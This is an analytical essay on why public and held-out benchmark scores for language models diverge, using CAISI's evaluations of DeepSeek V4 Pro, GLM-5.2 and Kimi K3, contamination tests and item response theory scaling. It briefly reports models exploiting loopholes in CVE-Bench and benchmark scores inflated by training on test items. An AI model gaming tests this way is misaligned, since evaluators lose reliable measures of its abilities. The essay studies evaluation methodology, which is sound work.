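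Mixing old and new tasks in a test can also reveal leaks if scores on the two are compared, as GSM1k did for school arithmetic. But with 60 tasks of each kind and scores near 50%, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so only a large benefit from having seen the old tasks would be detectable.

CAISI has stopped using some tests. In July 2026 it listed six as "historical benchmarks", including Cybench and its partly private version of CVE-Bench, and reported no GLM-5.2 scores for any of them. It doesn't explain why. Cybench's answers were online, models had exploited loopholes in CVE-Bench, and scores on MMLU-Pro were already near 90% in 2025, so leaked questions are only one possible reason. CAISI doesn't say whether it has replaced any items in PortBench, or how many times it would send the same programs to a company before replacing them.

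## What a gap between public and private scores can show

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and compared its scores with DeepSeek's own. The model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, by DeepSeek's figures. It was closer to GPT-5, then eight months old, by CAISI's figures, which included two held-out tests.

The gap could mean that DeepSeek trained its model on the public tests. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) similarly argues that a model may have "fooled" a public benchmark if it does much better on it than on a private one in the same domain. But the same pattern could also have several other causes.

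| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-5.4 mini (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | V4 Pro (%) | Odds ratio, GPT-5.5 to V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Held out | 78 | 41 | 60 | 44 | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Held out (semi-private) | 79 | No score | 63 | 46 | 4.4 |
| CTF-Archive | Public | 71 | 32 | 46 | 32 (partly estimated) | 5.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81 | 73 | 79 | 74 | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79 | 74 | 72 | 74 | 1.3 |
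| GPQA Diamond | Public | 96 | 87 | 91 | 90 | 2.7 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | 100 | 90 | 92 | 97 | Undefined |
| PUMaC 2024 | Public | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 | 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 | Public | 99 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 4.1 |

The gap between public and private scores is best judged by comparing models. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on the private PortBench. V4 Pro's own score was 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, but that difference alone means little because the tasks are different.

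Differences in points can mislead, since going from 90% to 95% halves a model's failures, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. The last column of the table therefore compares the odds of success:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)].

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5 had 4.3 successes for each failure and V4 Pro had 2.8, a ratio of 1.5. The PortBench figure is rougher because that test gives partial credit.

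By this measure, some public tests look more like the private ones. The ratio for SMT 2025 is 4.1, though the scores are only 3 points apart. But ratios are unstable when scores are this close to 100%. With the unrounded scores that CAISI published in July, the ratio falls to 3.4 for SMT and 2.3 for GPQA, and the standard errors are consistent with an SMT ratio anywhere from about 1 to 12.

The contrast in software engineering is better supported. If the models' errors are independent, the 95% interval is about 1.1 to 2.2 for SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 to 7.7 for PortBench. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

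The widest gap, 39 points, is on CTF-Archive, which CAISI later called public. For V4 Pro's score there, CAISI used results from a subset of the challenges and estimated the rest with its statistical model. CAISI doesn't give the size of the subset or say whether results from other benchmarks affected the estimate. If they did, a low score on PortBench could have lowered the one on CTF-Archive, and the two scores would not be independent evidence.

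### Contamination

Both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 have probably seen some of the public SWE-bench fixes, so contamination would have to have helped V4 Pro more.

Contamination would also need to have a large effect to explain the gap. For GPT-5.5 to lead by the same odds ratio on both software tests, V4 Pro would have to score about 49% on SWE-bench Verified instead of 74%. Contamination would therefore have to add 25 points to V4 Pro's score, or roughly 120 of the 489 problems, and nothing to GPT-5.5's. In the Qwen experiment described earlier, training on three copies of every test item raised the average score by about 11 points.

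Equal exposure would explain much less. If each model recalled the fix for half of the problems it would otherwise have failed, then without recall GPT-5.5 would have scored 62% and V4 Pro 47%, and the odds ratio would have been 1.8 instead of 1.5.

GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as V4 Pro, with 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, so the drop is not unique to DeepSeek. V4 Pro's PortBench score is also about what one would predict from the American models' scores. A straight line between the scores of GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 (79% and 60%) gives 44% on PortBench for a model that, like V4 Pro, scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified. Two models are a weak basis for a prediction, but nothing here suggests that DeepSeek's public score was unusually inflated.

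CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 has more pairs to compare and includes two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. PortBench is the only non-public test in this table.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 (%) | V4 Pro (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
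| ExploitBench | 21.4 | No score | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 70.5 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 95.0 |

Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost to it by 17 on PortBench. Each difference is more than 2.5 times its standard error. If V4 Pro's gap were proof of contamination, Opus 4.8 would be at least as suspect. Anthropic's training data might contain more of the SWE-bench fixes than OpenAI's, but Opus 4.8 might also be better at fixing bugs than at porting programs.

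Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 was significantly below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 were only about 4 points apart. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were within each other's margins of error on both tests.

Leaks can still distort comparisons. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models before fine-tuning) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving these items zero credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. That correction is probably too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorised. Even so, contamination can't be assumed harmless just because the V4 Pro results don't demonstrate it.

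### Benchmarks the developer chose

A developer can also make its model look good without training on any test, by reporting only the tests on which it does well. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with other leading models on 22 benchmarks. V4 Pro came first on only three. It beat Opus 4.6 on eight of the 21 benchmarks for which both have scores and lost on 13, often narrowly. These results suggest that DeepSeek selected benchmarks to favor its model only slightly, if at all.

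DeepSeek could have favoured certain kinds of task when choosing which benchmarks to report. CAISI ran seven that DeepSeek hadn't reported. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive, but beat it on FrontierScience and all three mathematics sets, so DeepSeek left out some results that would have helped it.

CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite before seeing the results, which protects well against choosing tests to make a model look bad. But its chart comparing its results with DeepSeek's shows only the benchmarks from that suite on which V4 Pro lags. Readers who look only at the chart will think the two evaluations disagree more than they do.

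For one of its own private tests, DeepSeek collected about 200 coding tasks from its engineers' work and kept 30 after quality checks. V4 Pro passed 67% of them, compared with 47% for Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Opus 4.5, or 73% when Opus 4.5 reasoned before answering. V4 Pro therefore scored slightly below Opus 4.5, although by DeepSeek's own figures it had matched the newer Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified. With only 30 tasks, though, each score has a standard error of 8 or 9 points.

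Another private set has 30 professional tasks in Chinese. Human judges who didn't know which model had written each answer rated V4 Pro at least as good as Opus 4.6 in 63% of cases. So private tests can favour V4 Pro too, and the choice of tasks may affect the results more than whether the tasks are public.

### Scores near the ceiling

When every model scores close to the maximum, a benchmark can't show how far apart they are. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro differed by about one problem out of 30 on OTIS-AIME. Their near-tie in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare on harder problems.

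The faulty items that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified may also keep a model that has never seen the fixes from scoring above about 84%. If the maximum score is c, the odds for a score p become p/(c − p). With c at 84% and unrounded scores, the odds ratio between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro rises from 1.5 to 3.8, close to PortBench's 4.5.

The real maximum score on CAISI's version is probably higher. Mythos Preview scored 89.6%, perhaps because it had seen some of the fixes or because CAISI counts the share of test cases passed. If the maximum were 90%, the ratio would be 2.0. Faulty items could therefore explain anything from a small part to most of the difference between the two software tests, even if V4 Pro was not contaminated.

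### Harder items

A private test may also be harder than the public one, even when its builders try to match them. Recht and colleagues studied this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, the experiment with new photographs described in the previous section. They divided the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

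Here S is the old test set and S′ is the new one, while D and D′ are the wider collections of images they represent. The first bracket measures how far researchers have tuned the model to the old test. The second measures how much harder or easier the new kind of image is, and the third is the difference due to chance.

With 10,000 new images, chance could explain only about 1 point of the drop of 11 to 14 points. Newer models lost less than older ones. Each extra point on the old set went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and with 1.7 in a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Tuning to the old set should have hurt the newest models most, since researchers had spent years improving scores on it.

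The remaining possible explanation was the images. The researchers had asked online workers to pick the images that matched a label, then built three new test sets based on how often workers picked each image. All the images came from the same photo site and had correct labels.

| How the researchers chose the images | Average share of workers who chose each image | Average change in accuracy from the old set (points) |
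|---|---|---|
| To match the old set's shares | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The most often chosen | 0.93 | +2.1 |

This one decision changed accuracy by about 14 points. PortBench and SWE-bench Verified differ in far more than one decision, so a lower score on PortBench is unsurprising.

Harder items alone do not explain why V4 Pro dropped so much more than GPT-5.5. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which accuracy is

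Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where s is the model's skill, μ is the average difficulty of the items, σ is the spread of their difficulty, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A change in μ alone moves every model by the same amount before that conversion. GPT-5.5 fell only from 81% to 78%, and an equal shift would take V4 Pro from 74% to about 70%, not to 44%.

A difference in the spread of item difficulty could explain more. Suppose SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of bugs that all these models can fix, plus some faulty items that they almost never pass. Few items would then separate a good model from a better one. If most PortBench tasks were of medium difficulty, the same difference in skill would produce a much larger gap between the models' scores there. But for this to explain everything, √(σ² + 1) would have to be almost four times as large for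 SWE-bench Verified as for PortBench, which seems a lot.

### A different skill

Fixing a reported bug in a large project may take a few lines once the model has found the right place. Rewriting a whole program in another language, by contrast, requires the model to understand the entire tool and keep track of many small behaviours, such as how the program handles an empty file.

Some evidence suggests that V4 Pro is weaker at long tasks generally. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, quotes UK AISI's finding that V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier, on The Last Ones, a long simulated attack on a company network. He also argues that open-weight models do best on short, fairly easy coding tasks. V4 Pro's low score on CTF-Archive, another agent test, and its high scores on mathematics and science questions fit this explanation.

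ARC-AGI-2 fits less well because its puzzles don't require long work with tools, though they do require the model to find an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. V4 Pro may be better at kinds of problem that were common in its training, whether or not the training data included the test items. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls this distributional contamination, where the items are new and held out but the model has practised so many problems with the same structure that it can skip the intended reasoning. If so, contamination is hard to separate from a real difference in skill. A model that has practised thousands of bug fixes has learned to fix bugs, but its score will be a poor guide to how well it handles other programming work.

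### The harness

The same model can get different scores on the same public items. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reports 80.6% for V4 Pro, while CAISI measured 73.6%. For Opus 4.6, DeepSeek's table gives 80.8% and CAISI found 79%. The two models are nearly level in DeepSeek's comparison and about 5 points apart in CAISI's. On GPQA, both organisations report about 90% for V4 Pro, and CAISI used DeepSeek's result to check its set-up.

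CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, agent software and token budget. DeepSeek used its own agent software, with up to 500 steps and a context of up to 512,000 tokens. A model that took all 500 steps and reread an average of 100,000 tokens at each would use 1 million weighted tokens on rereading alone, twice CAISI's limit for this benchmark. Few bug fixes are likely to need that much, but the hardest might.

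A more dramatic example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private set with one harness and 99.9% with another. The items were equally secret both times, so secrecy doesn't explain the difference.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
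|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

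OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the explanation.

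Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

To guard against this, CAISI ran PortBench with the same harness and budget for every model and preserved V4 Pro's internal reasoning, as DeepSeek recommends, so a repeat of the ARC-AGI-3 problem is unlikely. But a uniform harness can still suit some models better than others, and CAISI doesn't report how many PortBench runs ended because the model ran out of tokens. If this happened more often to V4 Pro than to GPT-5.5, part of V4 Pro's gap would come from the budget.

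### A case in which public and private tests agree

The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI compared models on ExploitBench, which is public, and The Last Ones, which is not. The Last Ones simulates a network of about 20 computers, and an attack on it involves 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

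| Model | ExploitBench, public (%) | The Last Ones, non-public (average step reached, of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US models (average) | 76.2 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4 | 11 |

The models rank in the same order on both tests. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, the model should have done better relative to the leaders on that public test than on the private network. Instead, it had 42% of the leaders' score on ExploitBench and got 60% as far as they did on the private network.

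These percentages aren't directly comparable. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps on the network need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models completed it in six and seven of ten. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

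The public scores also depend on the set-up. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench two weeks earlier. Neither publication explains the 3-point increase, which is too small to change the order here.

Kimi K3 does much better on general benchmarks. thezvi cites a preliminary, unofficial result that places it between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on Epoch AI's combined index, but he expects benchmarks to somewhat overstate its practical ability. He notes that Moonshot ran all its tests at maximum effort, typically using far more tokens than the leading US models do in similar tests.

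The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on outputs from Anthropic's models. Anthropic blocks advanced cyberattack requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of advanced attacks. This could make a model strong on general tests and weak on cyber tests, whether the test items are public or private. The evidence is indirect, and thezvi objects that hacking and ordinary programming are largely the same skill. He also mentions a private cyber benchmark on which Kimi K3 did about as well as GPT-5.5, so private tests don't all agree.

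### Designs that could isolate contamination

Evaluators can separate contamination from these other explanations by comparing items that differ in exposure and as little else as possible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a matched control, a set of unreleased tasks as difficult as the public ones. For a model m, the measure is

inflation gap(m) = score(m, public) − score(m, matched control).

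The main difficulty is matching the private test to the public one. One test built to match a public question-answering benchmark passed four statistical checks that it was indistinguishable from the original, yet some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public version. This suggests that their public scores were inflated, but the checks may have missed a difference in difficulty. GSM1k, the new set of arithmetic problems, has the same weakness.

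An easier method is to write all the items together and publish only some of them. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most models scored higher on the public half, with an average gap of 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. The paper treats these gaps as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence of contamination. If the public half were easier, every model would have a gap, so it is more useful to compare the size of the gap across models. OpenAI's models have the largest average gap, so they would deserve the closest examination.

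Results on public and private items can also agree closely. On *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, ability estimates from the public and private items correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations. No model stood out as doing better on the public items than on the private ones. This suggests that the two sets are well matched, though it would be a weak test of contamination if the public items were too new for any developer to have trained on them.

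DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro scored 73.6% on the public half of MCP-Atlas, almost the same as Opus 4.6's score. Running both models on the private half would be a much cleaner test of contamination than comparing scores on SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, because the type of task would stay the same.

Researchers can also compare scores by date, because a model can't have memorised a contest that took place after its training ended. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared scores on competition problems from before and after each model's cutoff. On what appears to be a seven-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.01 points higher on the older problems, OpenAI's o3 0.44 higher and DeepSeek's R1-0528 0.40 higher. Only Gemini's difference was statistically significant. Newer problems may simply be harder, and the study had only 29 that were new to all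 three models.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a model's confidence, rather than its accuracy, to test for contamination. It measures how the model's confidence in a text changes after the model sees other examples from the same benchmark. These examples usually raise its confidence less if it has memorised the benchmark. For six models, the median contamination score was 5 to 15 points lower for contest years after the training cutoff. But such comparisons depend on the developer's stated cutoff, and most developers publish neither their training data nor enough detail to check that date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a related test, which checks whether scores on one benchmark rise relative to scores on others after that benchmark's release.

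The most precise approach is to examine individual items. In educational testing, an item shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability have different chances of getting it right because they belong to different groups. A leaked item would similarly favor models that have been exposed to it over equally capable models that haven't. But nobody outside the companies knows which models have been exposed, and newer models are usually both more capable and more exposed.

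*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tests each model on an item's original wording and on a paraphrase. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised the text should do better on the original. The paper concludes that contamination rarely changes rankings, which is more reassuring than the result in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. The disagreement may come partly from the methods. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives zero credit for leaked items, which lowers a model's score even if it could have solved them, whereas a paraphrase may miss a model that has learned the solution in another form. To catch a model that has learned a pattern, *Benchmark Contamination* recommends changing names and numbers and adding irrelevant clauses, and choosing these changes before scoring.

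Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also expose memorisation, because a capable model should disagree with them unless it has learned the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to find likely errors in seven benchmarks, then looked for models that agreed with those errors unusually often. Such methods are still uncommon for comparing developers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes tests for differential item functioning across model families as "still nascent".

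SWE-bench Verified suits this approach because a model that has never seen the fixes should fail most of the benchmark's faulty items. If OpenAI shared its list of about 82 faulty items, CAISI could compare the pass rates of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini on them. If V4 Pro passed 30% and GPT-5.4 mini passed 15%, the difference would be more than twice the standard error, which would suggest that V4 Pro had seen more of the fixes. Equal pass rates would be harder to interpret because both models might have seen the fixes.

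## How results from both kinds are combined into one capability scale

CAISI combines a model's results on public and private benchmarks into a single score, then uses that score to estimate how many months the model is behind the frontier. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. From these scores, CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. This estimate depends on a statistical model, how much weight CAISI gives each benchmark, and how it counts the time.

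### From answers to a score

The statistical model comes from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. IRT estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from a table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic (1PL) model, in which model i solves item j with probability

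p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty solves it half the time. The odds of success are

p / (1 − p) = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ),

so if two models attempt the same item, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The ratio is the same for every item, easy or hard.

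CAISI rescales θ so that, as in chess ratings, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving an item. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of items that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of items that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the 95% range for the odds ratio is about 11 to 18.

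The gap is smaller in the benchmark scores because averaging over tasks of mixed difficulty shrinks the odds ratio. Even on CTF-Archive, where GPT-5.5's lead was widest, its odds of success were only about five times V4 Pro's. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and V4 Pro nearly always solves four, almost never solves another four, and solves the last two half the time. Its score is 50%. GPT-5.5 solves the last two 93% of the time and does about the same as V4 Pro on the rest, so it scores 59%. Its odds are 14 times V4 Pro's on each task but only 1.4 times as high on the whole benchmark.

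Nobody can observe θ or δ directly. The usual way to estimate them is to find the values that make the actual pattern of successes and failures most probable. At the best fit, every model satisfies

Σ wⱼxᵢⱼ = Σ wⱼpᵢⱼ,

where x is 1 for a solved item and 0 for a failed one, w is the item's weight, and the sums cover the items the model attempted. In other words, a model's predicted weighted score has to equal its actual one. If CAISI fits its model this way, two models that took the same tests will always rank in the order of their weighted averages. IRT then affects only how far apart they are. It can change the order only when models have taken different tests.

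The equation also works with partial credit, where x can be a fraction such as 0.75. But CAISI describes its method only for right and wrong answers and doesn't explain how it handles PortBench.

A score has no meaning on its own, because adding 100 points to every θ and every δ would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Scores also shift when evaluators add models or tests. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which proposes a different kind of scale, notes that IRT estimates depend on which test-takers are in the data.

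The research group Epoch AI publishes a similar composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and its scores have shifted noticeably. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a gap of around 7 points as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in its May 2026 data those two models are less than 3 points apart. A CAISI score of 800 from May may likewise not be equivalent to an 800 from July. CAISI also fits its overall and cyber scales separately, so a model's scores on the two can't be compared.

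### How much each benchmark counts

Without weights, large benchmarks would dominate the result. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 489 items, while OTIS-AIME has 30. In the May evaluation, CAISI weighted its five domains equally and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally.

| Domain | Benchmarks reported for V4 Pro | Weight of each (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive | 20 |
| Software engineering | PortBench, SWE-bench Verified | 10 |
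| Natural sciences | FrontierScience, GPQA Diamond | 10 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME, PUMaC, SMT | 6.7 |

The two held-out sets, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, together account for 30% of the weight. These two and CTF-Archive are the three tests with the widest gaps, and together they account for 50%. One OTIS-AIME problem counts about 11 times as much as one SWE-bench problem.

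These weights are approximate, because CAISI fitted its model to 16 benchmarks but reported V4 Pro's results on only nine. The other seven probably include the six older benchmarks that CAISI listed in July as still part of its calculation: Cybench, CVE-Bench, Breakpoint, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and MMMLU. These older benchmarks help place older models such as GPT-5 on the scale.

They could also change the weights for V4 Pro. With the six older benchmarks in the suite, CTF-Archive would be one of three cyber tests and GPQA one of five science tests, while ARC-AGI-2 would still be the only abstract reasoning test. If CAISI fixed the weights for the whole suite but ran only the nine tests on V4 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 would make up about 29% of the evidence on V4 Pro. The two held-out sets would make up 39%, and the three tests with the widest gaps 49%. This calculation leaves out the seventh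 benchmark, which CAISI doesn't identify.

The choice of weights matters a great deal for V4 Pro. The table below gives weighted averages of the May scores under four schemes.

| Tests and weights | GPT-5.5 (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, equal domains | 83 | 71 | 63 |
| All nine, equal benchmarks | 87 | 77 | 72 |
| Without PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, equal domains | 84 | 75 | 71 |
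| Also without CTF-Archive, equal domains | 89 | 85 | 84 |

On the six tests that remain in the last row, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are less than a point apart. CAISI reads DeepSeek's own results as also placing V4 Pro close to Opus 4.6, so the three removed tests could account for the whole disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek about how the two models compare. One of the three, CTF-Archive, is public, so the disagreement isn't simply between public and private testing.

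Weighting domains equally is a reasonable default, but it isn't right for every purpose, even though CAISI committed to its suite in advance. A set of abstract puzzles counts twice as much as PortBench, which is much closer to work people pay for. Someone who wanted a model for mathematics would have little use for either benchmark.

### Missing results

Few models take every test, so their average scores may not be directly comparable. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, has no ARC-AGI-2 score because CAISI had technical problems with the run. On the four domains that both it and V4 Pro took, V4 Pro averages 67% and GPT-5.4 mini 65%, using CAISI's weights. Including V4 Pro's 46% on ARC-AGI-2 lowers its average to 63%, below GPT-5.4 mini's. Item response theory (IRT) adjusts for the difficulty of the tests each model took. Because other models' results show that ARC-AGI-2 is hard, IRT places V4 Pro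 51 points ahead on the capability scale.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations in which simple averages ranked systems badly when results were missing and tests differed in difficulty, while IRT recovered the true order. As stated in the paper, most of the data came from an IRT model, which favours IRT. The GPT-5.4 mini case is a small example, with real scores, of the same problem with averages.

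IRT can also fill in missing results, such as those for the CTF-Archive challenges that CAISI didn't run on V4 Pro. The natural way is to take each skipped challenge's difficulty from other models' results, calculate V4 Pro's chance of solving it, and average those chances with the actual results. If V4 Pro's ability is 800, a challenge with a difficulty of 1,000 would count as 0.24 of a success. The estimate adds no new evidence about V4 Pro, so it won't reflect whether the model is unusually good or bad at the skipped challenges.

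The reason results are missing also matters. A technical fault is probably harmless, because it has little to do with how well the model would have done. But if evaluators stopped testing a model on the longest tasks because it was doing badly, or if the model refused the most dangerous tasks, the remaining results would be a biased measure of its capability. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab recommends methods that account for why results are missing.

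Kimi K3 is the extreme case, because UK AISI and CAISI placed it on the cyber scale using ExploitBench alone. Its wide margin of error probably understates the uncertainty, because it doesn't account for whether ExploitBench is typical of cyber work in general. Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57% to 41%) but lower on CTF-Archive (66% to 71%). If CAISI had tested those two models on only one of these benchmarks, their order would have depended on which one it picked.

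### What the model assumes

The 1PL model assumes that a single ability, θ, determines how well a model does on everything, so a model with a higher θ should be expected to do better on every benchmark. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving any given item should be about three times as high. But V4 Pro scored higher on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. V4 Pro solved 97% of OTIS-AIME, so Opus 4.6 should have solved about 99%, but it solved 92%. Most of these differences are small enough that each could be due to chance. Together with V4 Pro's large deficits elsewhere, they suggest that V4 Pro has a different mix of strengths from Opus 4.6, which a single number can't express.

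In its July assessment, CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Statisticians can estimate several abilities for each model instead of one, and CAISI takes a simple step in that direction by measuring cyber ability on a separate scale.

The 1PL model also assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter (2PL) model drops this assumption by giving each item its own discrimination, a:

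p = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

If one model's θ is 1 higher than another's, before any stretching of the scale, its odds of success are 1.35 times as high on an item with a discrimination of 0.3 and 20 times as high on an item with a discrimination of 3. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found roughly this tenfold range of discrimination within each of eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Those benchmarks measure whether models respond safely, so the range could be different for PortBench or GPQA. But SWE-bench Verified has dozens of faulty items, so its items probably differ in discrimination too, and a 1PL model would count a success on a faulty item as much as one on a sound item.

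CAISI says it chose the 1PL model for its simplicity and strong predictive performance, but hasn't published the comparison. The small amount of data supports the choice. With 35 models, CAISI has at most 35 results for estimating each item's difficulty, and a 2PL model would have to estimate the item's discrimination from the same results. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions to test four estimation tools. The traditional tools sometimes couldn't handle large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities were clustered or skewed. CAISI's data could have both problems, since it covers few models and many of them are near the frontier.

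One remedy is to pull the estimates towards typical values, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* does. It then checks the result by splitting the models into two halves, choosing the 25 items that discriminate most among the models in one half, and measuring how much of that discrimination remains in the other. CAISI could similarly fit its scale to half of the models and test whether the item difficulties are similar for the other half.

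Finally, the model assumes that no test-taker has an advantage on particular items beyond its general ability. Contamination breaks this assumption. Suppose there are five equally weighted domains with one benchmark each, and every item has the same difficulty. A model that solves half of the items in every domain has θ = δ. If it has seen one of the benchmarks and scores 75% there, its average rises to 55%, and the new estimate is

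θ − δ = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20,

or about 35 points on CAISI's scale. If the leaked benchmark shared its domain with a clean one, the gain would be about 17 points.

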